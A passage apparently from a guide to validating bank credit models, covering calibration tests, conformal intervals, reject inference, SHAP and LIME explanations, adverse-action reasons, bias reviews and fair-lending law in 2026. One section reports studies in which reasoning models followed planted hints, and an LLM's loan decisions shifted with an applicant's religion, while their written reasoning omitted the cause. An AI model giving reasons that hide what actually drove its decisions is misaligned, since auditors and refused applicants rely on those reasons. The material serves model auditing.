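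The assumption makes a large difference to the results in practice. Casellina and colleagues applied both kinds of test to 45 European banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. The ordinary test flagged 16.7% of the banks' exposures as having understated default risk. The test that allowed for correlation between borrowers and between years flagged about 3%.

The correction also lets bad models pass. Suppose the true long-run default rate is 6%, so the loan-default model understates risk by a third. With the limit at 390 defaults and a correlation of 5%, the bank would catch the error in only about one year in five. Testing over several years helps, but less than it seems to, because bad years tend to follow one another.

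Even when defaults are independent, a small error can make a model fail on a large portfolio. A model that predicts a default rate of 0.83% when the actual rate is 0.92% passes on 3,000 borrowers and fails on 50,000. The prediction for one real group of 9,493 borrowers failed, although one 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed. That failure added about €29 billion to the total of miscalibrated loans. Validators should therefore report the size of the error and what it costs, as well as whether the model passed. In the example, 30 extra defaults cost the bank about $180,000 on $50 million of loans.

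The test also checks only whether a model understates risk, because supervisors worry about banks that hold too little capital. A model that overstates risk passes. For the European loans, predicted default rates averaged 1.5 times the actual ones. This may be prudent when a bank sets its capital, but the same error in an approval model would lead the bank to reject good applicants.

So the bank should treat the 230 defaults as inconclusive. The most useful next step would be to check how similar loans from other lenders did in the same year. If their defaults also ran 15% above normal, the economy is the likely explanation. Otherwise, a fault in the model becomes more likely.

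### Weak segments and unstable decisions

A model can be right on average but wrong for some groups of borrowers, because its errors cancel out. In an illustration by Casellina and colleagues, predicted and actual default rates are both 3.29% across 2,200 borrowers, but in the riskiest grade the model predicts 8.9% and the actual rate is 12%. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend splitting results by variables such as loan type and credit score. They also recommend clustering, which groups similar borrowers automatically, to find weak spots nobody thought to look for. A review for bias includes the same comparison between groups protected by law.

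If validators search for weaknesses by testing a sound model on 40 borrower segments at the 5% level, they should expect about two false alarms. They can guard against this by searching in one half of the test loans and confirming in the other. Suppose the worst segment in the first half is borrowers under 25 with short credit histories, with 54 defaults against 36 predicted. If the second half also has about 54 defaults in that segment, the weakness is probably real, but if it has 37, the first result was probably noise.

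Robustness tests change the inputs slightly and count how many outputs change. Validators might add random errors of up to 2% to each applicant's income and rerun the 60,000 automatic decisions. If 1,200 of them switch between approval and refusal, 2% of decisions depend on differences smaller than the errors in a typical payslip record. Tree models are prone to such switches because their scores jump at fixed thresholds, so incomes of $39,990 and $40,010 can fall on opposite sides of a split.

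This kind of test needs no outcomes, so the bank can run it before any loans mature, but for the same reason it cannot measure accuracy. A model that gives every borrower a 4% risk is perfectly robust, even though it cannot distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. Validators should compare the loan-default model with the simpler challenger on both robustness and accuracy, since a slightly less accurate model may be worth using if far fewer of its decisions depend on noise.

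### Prediction intervals and what they assume

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range or set of outcomes with a stated chance of containing the true one. In the split version that Sudjianto and Zhang describe, developers train the model on one part of the data and measure its errors on another. For a model that predicts an amount, such as the loss on a defaulted loan, they might find that 90% of errors are below $1,500. A new prediction of $6,000 then becomes an interval from $4,500 to $7,500.

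For a yes-or-no outcome, the method gives a set that can contain "repays", "defaults" or both. Validators can define the error as one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. In the two-band example, the error is 0.02 or 0.12 for borrowers who repaid and 0.98 or 0.88 for those who defaulted. Since 96% of borrowers repay, the 90% cut-off falls at 0.12. Every new applicant gets the set "repays", which is right 96% of the time and wrong for every defaulter. This meets the guarantee but is useless for the model's purpose. Developers can set a separate cut-off for defaulters, but many more sets will then contain both answers.

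The guarantee also requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Loans from before and after a recession fail this condition. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) describes the assumption as "routinely violated" in economic data that arrive over time.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a target of 90% coverage, meaning the prediction set should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Four of the five met the target on test patients from the original dataset, but coverage for all five fell to between 21% and 25% on patients from another dataset.

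Developers can partly repair the method by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, or to recent cases. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that weighting by resemblance works if the weights are correct, while weighting by recency gives approximate coverage that worsens as the drift grows. The regime-aware method for economic forecasts kept its coverage closest to the target through the inflation surge of 2021–23, but its intervals were wider than a rival method's. Before relying on a 90% interval, the bank should check that it contains the outcome for 90% of the out-of-time loans.

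### The applicants the bank refused

If the loan-default model passes all these tests, the bank has good evidence that it ranked approved personal-loan applicants well in 2024 and estimated their twelve-month risk about right. The evidence is much weaker for a recession or for loans on different terms, and it doesn't cover business loans at all. It also leaves out the people the bank refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid, even though the model will score people like them every day.

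Suppose loan officers approved 700 of 1,000 applicants with similar records, and 28 of the 700 (4%) defaulted. If all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate for the whole group is 2.8%. If all would have defaulted, it is 32.8%. More data of the same kind can't narrow this range, because it would also lack outcomes for refused applicants.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assumes a limit on how far the odds of default may differ between seen and unseen cases with the same records, and uses it to bound the average size of a model's worst errors. If the odds among refused applicants are between half and twice those among approved ones, the default rate among refused applicants lies between 2.0% and 7.7%, and the rate for the whole group between 3.4% and 5.1%. The factor of two has to come from outside the data. It could be too low if loan officers refused people because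 of something in their letters that is not in the model's data, as they may have done. The bounds also require that the bank approved some applicants of every kind. Its automatic cut-offs break that condition by refusing everyone above a certain score.

Banks have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. One approach relies on a "shadow variable", which predicts default but did not influence the lender's decision. Its values among refused applicants would help estimate how many of them would have defaulted. Bücker looked for one in the German bank's data, which covered 9,780 applications, 4,000 acceptances and 169 defaults. The 2013 study had used months at the current address, but this barely predicted default, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 10 is the conventional minimum. Of the 13 recorded characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that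 minimum, but the bank had relied on it heavily when choosing whom to accept. The data of the online lender Lending Club, with 1.8 million applications from 2014, contained no usable shadow variable either.

The general reason is that a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them, so a good predictor in its records has probably influenced its decisions. Bücker also asked what the German data could support if, among existing customers with identical records, a good risk was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. Under that assumption, of the nine scorecard coefficients that had looked statistically significant among accepted borrowers, only the one for the lowest credit bureau class was still clearly positive or negative at 95% confidence.

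Some checks appear to test a model but don't compare its predictions with outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones and rated 97% of them high risk. The study took this as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk, but the model and the earlier decisions could also agree because both were too harsh on the same businesses.

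The bank can find out directly by lending to some of the people the model would refuse. If it approved 300 of them at random and 30 defaulted, it could estimate their default rate at about 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. The defaults would cost about $180,000 before counting interest from the other loans. The bank could learn more for its money by choosing which groups to sample. Mansouri ran experiments that hid known loan repayments and then revealed about 16% of them. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the method picked the most informative cases, against 16% when it picked at random. Within each group, the bank should still choose applicants at random, or its officers will pick the ones they expect to repay. It should also keep the loans small, because some of these borrowers will end up with debts they can't pay.

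## Explainability reviews and what they can show

Outcome tests show how often a model is wrong, but not why it rated a particular applicant as high-risk. Validators look for reasons partly to check that the loan-default model relies on sensible factors, which is why the Federal Reserve lists "interpretability measures" among the ways to assess conceptual soundness. Validators also use explanations to find errors, and the bank needs explanations because it must tell applicants why it refused them.

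A wrong explanation does more damage in some of these uses than in others. If a tool wrongly ranks account balance as the most influential input, validators may lose an afternoon checking that field for leakage. But an applicant who receives a wrong explanation in a bank's refusal letter may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

Explanations are least useful for confirming that a model is sound. Income, debt and payment history would top the list of most influential inputs for almost any credit model, including one that misreads annual income as monthly. A sensible list is therefore weak evidence that the model works, though a strange one is a good reason to investigate.

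### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. An input's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, cites a 2024 survey that found SHAP among the most widely used explainability methods at UK financial firms.

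Suppose a model uses only income and debt. For one applicant, the predicted risk is 4% with neither known, 6% with income known, 7% with debt known and 13% with both known. Income adds 2 points if it comes first (from 4% to 6%) and 6 points if it comes second (from 7% to 13%), so its Shapley value is the average, 4 points. Debt adds 3 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its value is 5 points. The two values add up to the 9-point gap between 4% and 13%.

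For a model with *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts that suit the type of model.

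The result is easy to misread. In the example, income alone adds 2 points and debt alone adds 3, which would bring the risk to 9%. The other 4 points come only from the combination, and the Shapley value splits them evenly. A typical income would lower the applicant's risk by 6 points on average, from 13% to 7%, but an applicant told that income contributed 4 points might expect it to fall by only 4.

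Explainability software can also treat an input as unknown in more than one way. The model can't run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with other applicants' values. If it draws incomes from all applicants, it may create unrealistic combinations, such as a $20,000 income with a $900,000 mortgage. If it draws only from applicants with similar debts, the combinations are realistic, but the software can attribute influence to an input the model never uses because that input is correlated with one the model does use.

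### Why explanations disagree

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the closest copies. The explanation depends on how much LIME alters the copies. Suppose the predicted risk is 9% for incomes below $40,000 and 5% for incomes of $40,000 or more, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%. For an applicant refused with an income of $39,000, changing income by up to $500 doesn't affect the predicted risk, so income looks irrelevant. If the changes range evenly up to $5,000 either way, 40% of the copies reach $40,000 and income looks important.

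A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which here is $1,000 more income. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that such explanations may suit ordinary customers better than technical ones. But a single decision may have several counterfactual explanations. Paying off $2,000 of debt might also have changed the decision here, so the bank has to choose which change to mention.

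Explainability tools sometimes disagree because they measure different things. SHAP compares an applicant with a reference group, while LIME describes how the model behaves for similar applicants. The two can therefore rank the inputs differently without either being wrong.

Explanations can also misdescribe the model. Sudjianto and Zhang warn that explanations added to a finished model are approximations that may be inaccurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite several earlier studies of this problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that methods that alter inputs are especially likely to be unstable, so small changes in an applicant's data can produce very different explanations. Rudin argued in 2019 that SHAP and LIME can be unfaithful to the model they describe, and Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that misleading explanations can look plausible. A developer could exploit the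 artificial applicants that such tools create. For instance, the developer could build a model that recognises impossible combinations of characteristics and scores them using only acceptable factors. The tool would then describe how the model scores artificial applicants rather than real ones.

In 2022 Bordt and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanation methods are poorly suited to adversarial settings because there is no unique, true explanation for them to recover. A dispute between a bank and an applicant it refused is roughly such a setting. If the bank can choose among several methods after seeing their results, it can pick the most convenient reason. Choosing the method before the model goes live, and recording the choice, removes much of that freedom.

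Validators can partly test whether an explanation tool reflects how a model works. They might run the tool on a model they have written to ignore postcodes, where any importance it assigns to postcode is an error. A failure is more informative than a pass, which is only modest evidence that the tool works on a model with several hundred decision trees. They can also replace an applicant's top-ranked inputs with typical values and check that the prediction changes more than when they replace low-ranked ones.

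Validators can easily test explanation tools that rely on sampling by running them repeatedly on the same decisions. Suppose they run a tool 20 times on each of 500 refused applications, and the top reason changes at least once for 60 applicants. The bank's main reason for refusal would depend partly on chance for 12% of the people it refuses.

### Models built to be readable

Developers can avoid many of these problems by limiting the model's form so that people can read it directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this interpretability, and use explainability for any account of why a model produced an output. The two terms have no settled meaning, and the US standards agency NIST uses them almost the other way round.

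An additive model is a sum of separate effects. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend a version that also allows interactions between pairs of inputs:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₗ(xⱼ, xₗ)

Here g₀ is the average prediction, each gⱼ is the effect of one input and each gⱼₗ is the extra effect of two inputs together. In the two-input example, the 13% risk would appear as 4 + 2 + 3 + 4, with the last 4 points labelled as the interaction that the Shapley value had split. (Developers usually add effects on the log-odds scale, but percentages keep the arithmetic simple.)

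A model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs of inputs. If developers keep only the ten most useful pairs, validators can inspect the whole model in 40 graphs, one for each input and one for each remaining pair. If account balance contains leaked information, its graph may show a suspicious drop in risk, almost to zero, above a certain balance.

A monotonic constraint forces a prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. A bank might require that extra income never increases predicted risk when everything else stays the same. Without the constraint, a few chance defaults among borrowers earning between $60,000 and $65,000 could raise predicted risk in that range, and the bank might refuse someone for earning too much. The constraint makes predictions less accurate if the true relationship changes direction. For example, someone with no credit accounts and someone with 20 may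 both be riskier than someone with three.

Some complex models can be understood only one case at a time. Sudjianto and Zhang describe neural networks that apply an exact linear formula within each region of the data, so a bank can see precisely how the model scored one applicant. But nobody can understand the whole model by reading thousands of these formulas.

The bank can measure whether a readable model is less accurate. In the earlier comparison with logistic regression, the boosted model had 210 defaults. If an additive model had 213, using it would cost $18,000 more, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The bank would have little reason to prefer the boosted model, which it can't read.

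### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions. The reasons must be specific, and citing a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders must include every principal reason, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable.

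For credit scores, the CFPB accepts two methods of choosing reasons, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. In the following example, the pass mark is 70 points and the applicant scores 45.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
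|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 4 |
| Debt | 15 | 25 | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 9 |

If the bank gives two reasons, they are income and debt under the first method, and debt and length of credit history under the second. The regulation allows either method, so an applicant can't assume the listed reasons are the only ones that mattered.

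Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which a boosted model doesn't provide. Shapley values can be used instead, but the bank should check that the resulting reasons resemble those from an accepted method. It should also avoid the version of SHAP that can credit unused inputs, because the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored.

If the score neither approves nor refuses an applicant and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons given must come from both the score and the officer's review. If the officer refuses because the file summariser invented a missed payment, a letter citing that payment would accurately describe what the officer considered, even though the applicant never missed one.

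A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may help with errors in customer data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account and give them a way to correct it. For example, an applicant told only that "income" was the problem would not learn that the bank had recorded $4,800 instead of $48,000.

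The federal rules on giving reasons for credit decisions have changed less than the guidance about them. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular warning that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too opaque to understand, the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) described specific reasons as a way for applicants to correct mistakes and improve their credit. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other documents, but said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". It also announced that it was cutting back enforcement and noted that states and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

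The duty to give accurate reasons does not depend on those circulars. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none concerns reasons for refusal. Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the CFPB issued a new circular on complex algorithms in May 2026. The column's description of the new circular closely matches the withdrawn 2022 one, so a bank should find the official text before relying on it.

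### Reasoning written by an LLM

Many LLMs write out a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to an answer. This text may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like the explanation a validator would want. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to interfere with that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the model had to answer before reasoning, or had its reasoning replaced with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.

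Another way is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. In 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs, the model switched to the suggested answer. Another LLM then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

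It did so in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer before. Model size explained little of the difference between models. Young compared each hinted answer with a single unhinted one, so some of the switches may have happened by chance.

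The results also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the judge put the acknowledgement rate at 53.9%, but a second method that accepted almost any mention of the professor put it at 97.3%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, using more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. It is therefore risky to compare percentages across the studies, though both found many omissions.

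In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hints, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers. A bank may therefore miss most of these admissions if its supplier hides the reasoning and provides only the final answer.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to banking. They had seven LLMs decide on loans, job applicants and university admissions, using pairs of applications that differed in one respect. An LLM proposed the factors to vary, and the researchers tested statistically whether each change flipped decisions more often in one direction than in the other. The loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications.

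Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application included a sentence identifying them as members of a minority religion. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either response would look reasonable to an auditor who saw only that file. The applications were artificial and included some unlikely combinations, but comparing the pairs revealed an influence that an auditor would usually miss by reading the model's reasoning.

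A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform the task without it, but also that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning change what follows, and links the reasoning's influence to the task's difficulty. The refund agent's written arithmetic may be worth checking if it has to add up nine overlapping fees, but its explanation for a simple yes-or-no request may have had little to do with the decision.

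Validators can run a paired test on the agent too. They might submit 500 refund requests twice, once as written and once with an added threat to leave the bank. Suppose 40 refusals become refunds and no refunds become refusals, but the agent's reasoning mentions the threat in only five of the 40 cases. Because an LLM can give different answers to identical inputs, validators should also resubmit the requests unchanged. If only four decisions change, the threat probably caused most of the 40 changes, whatever reasons the agent gave.

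### Whether good results are enough

Some regulators want banks to understand any model they rely on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it. The Basel Committee similarly wrote in 2001 that a black box its users don't understand gives no confidence in a bank's credit ratings. Without an explanation, a bank may also fail to notice that a model is underpricing some risk until it has losses.

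The opposing argument is that understandable models can be worse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators, who observed that AI can give unintuitive results that prove to be better estimates than a traditional model's. Requiring every result to look plausible would reject some of these improvements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also find it ironic that, under current guidelines, a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating and so leads to stricter demands for explanation.

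They propose accepting less explainability in return for better performance, provided that the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards. For models that set regulatory capital, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain types of risk or set a floor on the capital figure the model produces. Suppose a standard method requires $100 million of capital, an opaque model estimates $60 million, and the floor is 70% of the standard figure. The bank would hold $70 million, which limits the harm if the model's estimate is too low, even if nobody can explain it.

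The bank can rely more on a model's results when it can observe them well. A card-fraud model may produce thousands of confirmed outcomes within weeks, so the bank can find most serious errors without understanding every prediction. The loan-default model's outcomes arrive slowly and leave out refused applicants, so validators also have to judge whether the patterns it learned are likely to hold. That is much easier when they can read the model's logic.

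A capital floor limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement, but no equivalent safeguard protects a person refused by an approval model. Even if the model's predictions were perfect, Regulation B would entitle that person to an accurate reason for the refusal.

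## Reviews for bias

A bank can give every refused applicant an accurate reason while its model refuses far more people from one racial group than from another. In a bias review, validators look for such gaps and try to find out whether the bank could avoid them.

US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a bank rejects applicants because they are women. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. A bank that rejects all part-time workers, and therefore more women than men, may be discriminating in this way.

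### Choosing groups and estimating who belongs to them

Validators first decide which groups to compare. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars creditors from discriminating against applicants because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because they receive public assistance or have exercised their consumer credit rights. States can protect more groups. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) also cover disability, pregnancy and sexual orientation. Few banks have the data to test all of these groups, so validators should record which ones they left out.

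To check a lending model for bias, reviewers need to know which group each applicant belongs to. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race and sex, but Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about them for other loans, with an exception for self-tests. Banks therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a certain group, and members of that group are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to the group are (0.30 / 0.70) × 4, or about 1.71, a probability of 63%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

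Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep using such estimates to check their own compliance. The agency declined in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that changed federal policy on disparate impact, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Comparing approval rates

The adverse impact ratio is a protected group's approval rate divided by the approval rate of the group with the highest rate. If a bank approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, the ratio is 0.75. That is below 0.8, the customary warning level, which US agencies set for hiring in 1978.

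The threshold is only a rough guide. If the bank approves 95% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio is 0.96, well above the threshold, but the first group is refused five times as often. Small samples also make the ratio uncertain. If the 45% comes from 200 applicants and the 60% from 1,000, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.64 to 0.88, so the bank can't be confident that the true ratio is below 0.8.

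Errors in estimated group membership can move the ratio across the threshold. Suppose 20% of the people the bank assigns to the first group belong to the second, and 5% of those it assigns to the second belong to the first. If these errors are unrelated to creditworthiness, the measured approval rates are 48% and 59.25%, which gives a ratio of 0.81 when the true ratio is 0.75.

The mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the first group has 1,000 applicants, and the estimate identifies only the 700 who live in neighbourhoods where the group is a majority. If those 700 are poorer than the other 300 and the bank approves 40% of them, the measured ratio is about 0.67. Validators can check for both problems by comparing the estimates with what applicants reported on mortgage applications.

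A low ratio alone doesn't establish its cause, because the groups may differ in income or debt. Validators can compare applicants with similar finances, but this can hide a problem if earlier discrimination affected those finances. Financial differences don't account for the whole gap in the US mortgage market. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites evidence that in 2023 lenders refused applicants of colour more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size.

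### Why fairness measures conflict

Approval rates do not show whether the bank was right to refuse an applicant. Validators might also want the model to have equally low error rates across groups, but this is often impossible when the groups' default rates differ.

Suppose a bank refuses applicants its model predicts will default. For each of two groups of applicants, the model's precision (the share of flagged people who would default) is 50%, and its detection rate (the share of people who would default that it flags) is 60%. The model treats the groups alike by these two measures.

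| | Group with 4% default rate | Group with 8% default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would default | 400 | 800 |
| Flagged, would default | 240 | 480 |
| Flagged, would repay | 240 | 480 |
| All who would repay | 9,600 | 9,200 |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 5.2% |

The false-positive rate is the share of good applicants the model wrongly flags, and it is twice as high in the second group. This follows from the arithmetic:

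false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

where *p* is the group's default rate. If precision and detection are the same in both groups and *p* is not, the false-positive rates must differ unless the model never flags a good applicant or never catches a defaulter.

The bank could lower the second group's false-positive rate to 2.5%, but another measure would have to change. If precision stayed at 50%, the detection rate in that group would fall from 60% to about 29%. If detection stayed at 60%, precision would have to rise to about 68%, so flags would be correct more often in one group than in the other.

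A bank has to choose a bias measure according to the harm it wants to prevent. False-positive rates matter most if the bank is worried about refusing people who would repay. Calibration within each group matters more if it uses the predicted risk to set interest rates. Validators should choose the measure before they see the results, since a bank that computes ten measures can usually find one that looks good.

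In practice the bank can't fill in the table, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. Its default records may also be biased. If branch staff reschedule loans more readily for one group, that group will have fewer recorded defaults, and a model trained on those records will underestimate the group's risk.

### Looking for proxies

A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic. Removing race from a model does little to reduce bias if the remaining inputs include proxies for it.

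Until September 2017, for example, the student loan lender Earnest used a model that scored refinancing applicants partly on the average default rate at the college they had attended. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that this input made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law.

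An input can be correlated with race without being a proxy for it. Income is correlated with race, for example, but it also directly affects a person's ability to repay. A more informative test is whether the input predicts default within each group. Suppose 4% of one group and 8% of another default, whatever college they attended. If the second group makes up half the borrowers from high-default colleges and a tenth of those from other colleges, the default rates are 6% at the high-default colleges and 4.4% at the others. College seems to predict default, but only because it indicates which group a borrower probably belongs to. If the difference between colleges persisted within each group, college would help predict repayment beyond indicating group membership, and the bank would have a better case for keeping it as an input.

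### The law at the end of 2026

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A lender's practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB then removed this test, and the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it. Disparate treatment remains unlawful, as does designing or applying a neutral-looking input as a proxy in order to favour or disadvantage a group.

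A statistical test can show that an input acts as a proxy but not what anyone intended. The bank's records of why it added the input and how it responded after validators reported the problem have therefore become more important under federal law.

The change is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop using it (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The OCC removed references to it from its guidance (Cooley). The CFPB had dropped it from supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

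The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The agency argues that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race but, unlike some other civil rights laws, does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Civil rights and community development groups sued in October to restore the old rule, the second such challenge according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

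Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over home loans, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The CFPB can't change that by amending Regulation B. Federal agencies may decline to bring such cases, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

States are taking different approaches. New Jersey's rules, in force since December 2025, prohibit unjustified disparate impact and explicitly cover lending institutions. Under them, a claim can challenge a policy that a lender has approved but not yet used, so pre-deployment test results may become evidence.

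Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law drops the earlier duty of care and the requirement for impact assessments, but now covers banks. The law also divides liability for discrimination between a system's developer and its user according to fault, and voids contracts that shift that liability. Goodwin expects these liability rules to encourage the testing that the law no longer requires. A legal challenge by x.AI could delay the law's planned start in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

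EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination. In services such as loans, EU directives ban neutral rules that particularly disadvantage people of a given race, ethnic origin or sex, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protection on other grounds, such as religion, depends more on national law. The EU's AI Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, requires developers to examine their data for bias, and allows them to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose when strictly necessary. An amendment has postponed these high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

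### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model or policy that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. To find one, developers can remove inputs, change the training settings or add a penalty for unequal approval rates during training. They then compare the results on the same loans.

Suppose the bank tests several versions of the loan-default model on 10,000 past loans, 2,000 of them to the smaller group. Each version picks 5,700 loans, and each default costs $6,000.

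| Version | Smaller group approved | Larger group approved | Adverse impact ratio | Defaults | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 45.0% | 60.0% | 0.75 | 120 | – |
| Without months at current address | 47.0% | 59.5% | 0.79 | 121 | $6,000 |
| With a mild penalty for unequal approvals | 49.5% | 58.9% | 0.84 | 124 | $24,000 |
| With a strong penalty | 55.0% | 57.5% | 0.96 | 150 | $180,000 |

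The bank has little reason to keep months at current address, since one extra default could easily be chance. The four extra defaults with the mild penalty could easily be chance too. The strong penalty does real harm, some of it to the additional borrowers who default. If developers tried 200 versions to find these, the best ones were probably also lucky, so validators should repeat the comparison on loans not used in the search.

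The law affects how far down the table the bank must go. Under the old federal test, an alternative had to serve the lender's purpose "as well", which would probably exclude the strong penalty. In New Jersey, it need not be "equally effective". *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) raises concerns about this standard. For housing finance, New Jersey also requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Nobody can test every possible model, but the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights allows a lender to meet this burden by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice, so a record of the search can provide most of the lender's defence.

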